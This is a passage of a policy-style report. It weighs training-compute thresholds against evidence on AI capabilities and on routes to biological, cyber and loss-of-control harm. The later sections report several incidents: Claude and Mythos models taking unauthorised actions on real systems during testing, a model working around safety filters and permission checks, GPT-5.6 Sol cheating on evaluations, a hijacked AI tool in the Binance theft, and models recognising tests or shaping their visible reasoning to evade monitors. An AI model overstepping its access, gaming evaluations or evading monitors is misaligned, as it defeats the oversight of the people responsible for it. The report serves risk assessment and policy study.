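L is the predicted loss. E is a floor that no model can get below, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that determine how large these two terms are and how fast they shrink. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, this gives:

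L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, split evenly between more parameters and more data, the predicted loss is 1.86. Perplexity falls from about 6.9 to 6.5.

Developers fit such curves to small, cheap models to predict the loss of an expensive one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

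The constants in a scaling law depend on the text, how the developer splits it into tokens and the design of the model, so each developer has to fit its own. Ultraviolet light, by contrast, splits CFC-11 at the same rate in every laboratory. The constants can be hard to estimate even for a single set of training runs. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed much of Hoffmann's data from a published chart and estimated the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

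### From loss to tasks

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any dangerous or valuable skill. The same 0.07 drop in loss could come from slightly better guesses at ordinary words everywhere, or from much better guesses at the few tokens on which a chemistry calculation depends.

Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes about one attempt in 200. At 98 percent it completes more than a third, and at 99.5 percent more than three quarters. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

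OpenAI's figures illustrate the gap between predicting a model's loss and predicting which tasks it can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress and published results for the company's models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's. A scaling law could have predicted that OpenAI would reach 0.76, but not that a model would begin to produce new mathematics at that loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had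 predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but the loss curve can't be used to predict what they will be.

A capable model can also have a high loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

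### Test scores against compute

Researchers can also compare training compute directly with test results, without using the loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because they had no figures for the compute used in that working.

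Their regression has this form:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term captures improvements that all developers share over time, and the developer term captures lasting differences between them. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would multiply the odds by 2.2. That would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, and a score of 90 percent to about 95 percent.

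The slope is not very precise, with a standard error of 0.19, and it differs by model size. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models by size, they found a slope of 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. At those rates, ten times the compute takes a small model from 50 to 75 percent, but a large one only from 50 to 61 percent.

The whole equation, which includes compute, date and developer, explains 53 percent of the variation in scores and leaves 47 percent unexplained. Compute alone explains 32 percent, and differences between companies explain most of the other 21. A typical small developer would need 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the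 same score.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from the sample. Of the 809 models, 770 are versions of 211 base models, many of which other people had modified. Mertens and colleagues gave each version the compute of its base model, so compute can't explain differences between versions of the same base model. Among the major developers' 122 models, the share explained by compute rises to 45 percent, and the unexplained share falls to 36 percent. That is a strong relationship by the standards of social science, but estimates of a particular model's score from its compute would still often be far off.

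When an ODP is wrong, chemists can usually trace the error to an atmospheric lifetime or a release factor and measure that quantity again. The unexplained variation in the compute regression combines the effects of data quality, fine-tuning, specialisation and luck, and nobody has measured them separately.

### The same capability for less compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. To measure it, researchers need a capability scale that remains useful longer than any single test, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly on most tests.

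Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by combining 38 tests, or benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a single capability number and each benchmark a single difficulty:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A rescaled version is now the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 stands at 150.

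The method uses no information about compute, so Ho and colleagues could check how much compute models of different dates had needed to reach the same capability. Their estimate of algorithmic progress was faster than those of earlier studies, but broadly consistent with them. The best known of those studies, by Anson Ho and others (2024), found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Later studies measure other things, and their results vary more widely. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

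| Source | Performance to match | Fall in training requirement | Approximate yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | A given loss on text | Half every 5 to 14 months | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 700-fold in 7 years | 2.5 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | A given MMLU-Pro score | 7.5-fold in about 1.6 years | 3.5 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | A given score on MATH Level 5 | 11-fold in about 1.6 years | 4.4 |
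| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from a major developer | 15 percent on MMLU-Pro | 50-fold in just over 2 years at most | 6 or more |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from any developer | 15 percent on MMLU-Pro | About 8,000-fold in 2.5 years at most | More than 35 |

The lower rates describe typical progress, and the higher ones describe the most efficient model anyone built. A company that wants to stay below a threshold will care about the higher rates, though it might not be able to match that efficiency at a larger scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and a lot in big ones, so there may be no single efficiency factor that applies at both 10^20 and 10^25 operations. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside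 the leading labs among the biggest unknowns in their field.

The choice of rate matters a great deal for any fixed threshold. Take a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today. After three years, it requires:

With threefold annual gains: 10^25 / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

With tenfold annual gains: 10^25 / 10³ = 10^22 FLOP

A hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need about 43 days for the first total and 28 hours for the second. Both are well below even the limit of 10^24 operations that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for MAGIC.

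The ozone treaty has no equivalent problem. The estimate of CFC-12's ODP has fallen by about a quarter since the 1980s, but the molecule is as destructive as it was then. The capability that a developer gets from 10^25 operations does change, and it changes more in one year than the estimate of CFC-12's ODP has in forty.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. In a post written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent as much training compute.

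Regulators usually count only the student's training run, which can greatly understate the compute used. Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold fall in the table, took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the count that Mertens and colleagues used. But Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into what was left. Training that original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, nearly 300 times as much. Most of the apparent saving was compute that Nvidia had already used to train the original.

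Developers can also have one model write training text for another. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft used about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget to generate such synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft's 60-fold efficiency advantage in the regression therefore probably comes partly from compute that OpenAI had used. The EU AI Act counts generating synthetic data toward its threshold, while the revoked American order did not. Even a careful count can miss related work, such as using models to filter data or to build practice environments with tasks and marking schemes, as the Chinese company Moonshot did for Kimi K2.

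Adding up all the upstream compute would require deciding how much of a teacher model's training compute to attribute to each of its students. A teacher may have hundreds of students, and the right share for each isn't obvious.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers have long used this to make models polite and helpful. Since 2024 they have also used it heavily to teach models to reason through problems in mathematics, science and programming.

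Reasoning training has been far more productive per operation than further pre-training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent, although the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. But o1 also uses more compute on each answer, so training may not explain the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case of gains from training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

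In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had worked on the 2020 scaling law, replied to Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised loss as a research tool but warned that it doesn't register reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures behind the argument, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

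| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but it scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

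Ivanov measured this drift more systematically in 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, dating from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their score on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, a little over half the rate of the best open-weight models as a group. So roughly half of recent progress, at least in open-weight models, does not show up in the loss. Ivanov cautions that the leading labs' closed models may behave differently.

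Training compute includes the compute used for reinforcement learning but not for inference. Users can increase inference compute by letting a model reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best result. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance of finding one in 500 attempts is over 99 percent. This repeated sampling fails where answers are hard to check, so it helps much more with code and mathematics than with tasks such as business strategy.

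A well-funded user could spend much more, for example $100,000 on a single hard problem. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour, that sum buys 50,000 chip-hours, or at most about 2 × 10^23 operations on the chips from the earlier example. This is under 2 percent of the European threshold. Training compute still matters, because a much weaker model would probably achieve less with the same budget. But a model's training compute is the same whether a user spends one dollar or $100,000 on a problem.

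Software around a model also adds to its abilities, without requiring any more training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code gives the model tools to edit files and run programs, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does markedly better on tests when it can use tools.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities "has weakened". It attributes this to reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model improves by competing with itself. It also mentions frequent updates, which make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

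### Loss and time horizons in 2026

Pre-training has since started to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should instead make the loss fall more slowly over time. In the Chinchilla example, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07 and the next by only 0.05.

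METR plotted the losses against release dates, so the chart can't separate better methods from more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pre-training, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity all at once. This mundane explanation fits the timing. If it is right, the steep line reflects a period of catching up, and the pace may not last.

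The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape might come from the measurement, since recent models train on more code and OpenAI measures loss on code. Ivanov's results make that less likely, because for the open-weight models it made little difference whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages.

METR's main measure of capability, the time horizon, behaved differently. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This growth isn't an acceleration, because METR had already shortened its estimate of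 the doubling time from seven months to about 3.5 for recent models, in an earlier update described in *METR Time Horizons*.

Changes in pre-training loss have not reliably matched changes in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while capabilities rose enormously. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows progress speeding up on three of its four measures in that period. Reasoning models progressed two to three times faster than other models, though mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In 2026 the loss began to fall sharply, but the broad capability measures stayed on their existing trend. To explain this mismatch, METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring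 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note.

Another possibility is that the capability measures are too crude to show the change. Atmospheric scientists can count ozone molecules, but no unit of capability is known to represent the same amount of progress at every point on its scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor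 of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent.

### Compute at the frontier

Compute is much more useful for identifying the most capable models at a given date. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute was about 5,000 times greater, which was enough on its own to account for the entire improvement in score.

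That result rests partly on a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute and Mertens and colleagues had to rely on a website's estimates for large proprietary models. GPT-4.5 also scored well below what their equation predicts from the estimated compute, so the estimate may be too high. However, when they repeated the analysis without any models whose data came from that website, scale was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

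Compute should still help identify the most advanced models at a given time, even though the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing. Useful methods spread, so developers at any one time draw on many of the same ideas, but the amount of compute they use varies widely. In the 809-model sample, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. A difference that large outweighs most differences in skill. Epoch AI criticizes compute counts but expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where companies spend the most. Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but advise against using them to track a particular level of capability over time.

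Within that leading group, models differ much less in training compute, and a better method can easily put a model trained with less compute ahead. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, but it scored lower on Anthropic's index than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

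## From model capability to catastrophic harm

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same trained model, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but filters block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. The two versions have the same training compute and underlying capability, but their hazards differ because different people can use them for different things.

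Even a perfect formula for predicting capability from compute would leave much of the harm model missing. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found that writers on the subject seldom spell out how AI would get from its present abilities to mass harm. Chin fills in the steps for six risks with flowcharts, but does not say how likely each one is. The six risks include help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and leading developers usually test for these three.

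Experts agree more about how AI capabilities are developing than about the harm that could follow. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They largely agree that capabilities are improving faster than many people expected and that current ways of managing the risks are insufficient, but they disagree about how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will be adequate.

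In the tables below, "measured" means someone has run an experiment or documented real cases. "Inferred" means the step is based on related evidence or expert judgement. "Not observed" means there is no public record of the step happening with AI.

### Help with biological weapons

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone who wants to cause harm gets answers from a model | Measured in part |
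| The answers are good enough to follow | Measured in written tests |
| The person can do the laboratory work | Measured with harmless materials |
| The person makes a dangerous agent | Inferred |
| The person releases it effectively | Not observed |
| It spreads and kills very large numbers of people | Not observed; inferred from natural pandemics |

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. A model's test score doesn't measure uplift. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recalled, but it was unclear how much of that skill a beginner could use.

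Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with computer-based tasks. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. People with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which means that many participants did not get the best results the models could produce. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting information with possible weapons uses, despite the models' safeguards.

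The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the five tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment involved a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes.

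Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent), a ratio of 0.79. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

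Most of the smaller results favoured the models. In the cell culture task, which required participants to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It gave an average uplift of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate of uplift in laboratory work is about a third of the figure for computer work, though the tasks also differed.

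In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Another common explanation for the lack of uplift is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily pick up from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

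Their main example is a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right pieces, and 12 of them finished the task, which suggested a 21 percent success rate for the lab work. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, which would raise the success rate to 41 percent. Those 29 may have been more able than the other participants, so the figure is probably somewhat high for novices in general. Still, choosing the pieces is purely computational, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

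*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI managed the cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with the equipment and materials provided.

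The models in the trial are now old. Time horizons on software tasks have doubled about four times since the trial ended, if the pace METR reported in November has held, and no laboratory trial of comparable size has tested models from 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's Beam model or a Chinese model, Kimi K3. This trial was small, involved no laboratory work and had no statistically significant result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

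Other trials are also small, and their results depend a good deal on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. But in a written planning exercise, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it.

Well-resourced attackers may be a greater worry than novices. Anthropic sets one threshold for models that can help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a higher one for models that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold, though it finds this hard to establish with confidence, and judges that the model falls short of the higher one. This judgement rests largely on small panels. Biology experts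 gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Even the trend from one model to the next isn't smooth. Anthropic also counts the critical errors in virology protocols that people write with a model's help. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, people averaged 5.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

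Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for risky biology research. Anthropic blocked the conversations. These cases show that such requests occur, but not how many people make them or how many intend harm.

The evidence on the later steps is mostly history from before AI. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, killed five people. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk, because such weapons are difficult to produce in practice.

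Researchers have had to rely on people's opinions to estimate how many deaths uplift might cause. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift.

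By this estimate, a fivefold gain in laboratory skill roughly doubles the risk. That may be a sensible guess, but nobody has measured the relationship, and the middle half of the original answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

### Help with cyberattacks

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A model finds software flaws and exploits them | Measured in tests |
| Criminals or governments use models in real attacks | Measured, from documented cases |
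| They succeed more often than they would have without AI | Inferred |
| An attack stops services that many lives depend on | Not observed with AI; limited cases without it |
| The damage spreads faster than people can repair it | Not observed on a catastrophic scale |

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological ones because researchers can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether it gets in, without difficult laboratory work. According to R&D World, OpenAI reported that on an internal, unpublished benchmark, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in a chain of attacks. OpenAI ran the model with access that ordinary customers don't get. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the system card.

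Test scores can mislead too. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) quotes METR as saying that its results for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not a "robust measurement" of the model's capabilities because it cheated so much. In an OpenAI simulation that R&D World describes, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy targets in 56 percent of runs. Astra avoided the decoys but solved only 1.3 percent of the runs legitimately.

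Attackers are using these tools. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group had presented its requests as defensive testing and split them into harmless-looking pieces. It got into only a handful of the targets, and the model's findings sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Real attacks have no control group, so nobody knows how many of these intrusions would have succeeded with older tools.

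Defenders can use the same skill. In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 and fixed 43 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Anthropic now sells a service, built on Mythos 5.1, that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and the answer may depend on how fast companies install the repairs.

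The worst cyberattacks so far have been expensive but not catastrophic. The US government put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian attack that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. To estimate the chance of mass deaths from an AI-assisted attack, we would need to know how often such improvised repairs fail.

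### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The hackers' record supports his view, since the FBI had blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

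Knowing the exact training compute of the model behind the tool would have given a regulator a rough idea of how capable the model was compared with others of its time. But the figure would have been the same for every company that used the model, including those that lost nothing. To see the danger at Binance, the regulator would have needed to know which systems the tool could reach, who could give it instructions and what it could do without a person's approval. A compute threshold like the European one also puts duties on the model's developer, but Binance connected the tool to its systems.

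It isn't even clear whether more compute would have raised or lowered the risk. A company is more likely to give wide powers to a capable tool, and those powers make it worth hijacking. But a stronger model may be harder to hijack with instructions planted in text it reads. On an outside test of such attacks, Mythos 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had released.

### Loss of control

| Step | State of the evidence |
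|---|---|
| A model can act alone and conceal what it is doing | Measured in tests |
| It does things that its developer or user did not want | Measured, from minor real incidents |
| It has access to systems where it could do serious damage | Inferred from how companies use models |
| It evades the people and programs that monitor it | Measured in tests |
| It works toward a harmful goal over a long period | Not observed outside artificial tests |
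| People cannot stop it, and a catastrophe follows | Not observed |

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop or correct it. This can cause harm that nobody intends, so controls on users would not be enough to prevent it.

The most serious public incidents happened during safety testing in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an outside evaluator's setup had connected it to the open internet. Claude may therefore have been doing what it thought the test required.

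That excuse is less convincing for another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on live websites and services. The safeguards were off in this case too. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the three earlier incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic employees.

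In ordinary use, the known failures are rare and mostly minor. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of outputs. It did so to finish the user's task, with no sign of a separate aim. At that rate, a million outputs could include up to a hundred such cases, and the figure counts only those the monitoring caught.

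Anthropic has published the most detailed series of risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026, Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Mythos Preview, but higher than for previous models. By September it had raised the rating to "low".

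These ratings are weaker evidence of rising risk than they appear. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating to reflect greater uncertainty after the testing incidents. The ratings are words, not probabilities, so an outsider can't tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk.

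These assessments depend on tests that models may recognise as tests. A November entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study of 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that behaves well when it recognises an alignment test may not behave as well in real work.

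Monitoring has a similar weakness. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) summarises experiments in which monitors that could read a model's written reasoning were very effective on tasks that needed such reasoning. This was largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading them. A year later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

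Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They disagree mostly about the last two steps in the table, where there are no cases that could settle the question. In November 2025, METR was still planning what it called the first comprehensive industry-wide assessment of near-term loss-of-control risk.

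### Access, intent, safeguards and defence

An AI model's effect on the world depends on people, who want different things and respond to each other, whereas chemistry and wind determine what a CFC does to ozone.

Access alone can make a large difference to the hazard a model poses. A developer that publishes a model for download can't later add a filter to other people's copies. Even a company that keeps its model on its own servers can leave some access unfiltered. The Next Web describes an access path on which Mythos Preview ran for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biology. Nobody stole the model, and Anthropic closed the path on the day it learned of the problem, so the hazard rose and fell within weeks.

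Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that whether an AI system becomes a weapon depends on its capability, the user's intent and the setting in which people use it. They say a compute threshold misses harmful systems below it and catches large ones that nobody would use as weapons. They point out that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on modest chips. This is a good argument against using compute to measure military usefulness, but a weaker one against using it to measure catastrophic risk, because a small model that recognises targets can't explain virology to a beginner.

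Small systems can also ruin lives. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes the fairly simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It singled out people on grounds such as dual nationality and low income, and led to unjust debts, broken families and suicides. Officials using the same program could have prevented much of this if they had been required to check each case properly.

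A capability that adds to one risk can also reduce another, or even the same one. Anthropic gave five teams of biologists and AI specialists 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease with the help of an AI model. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant disease specialists from those of teams without, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns this ability to replace scarce experts, which in this exercise helped people plan how to protect a food supply.

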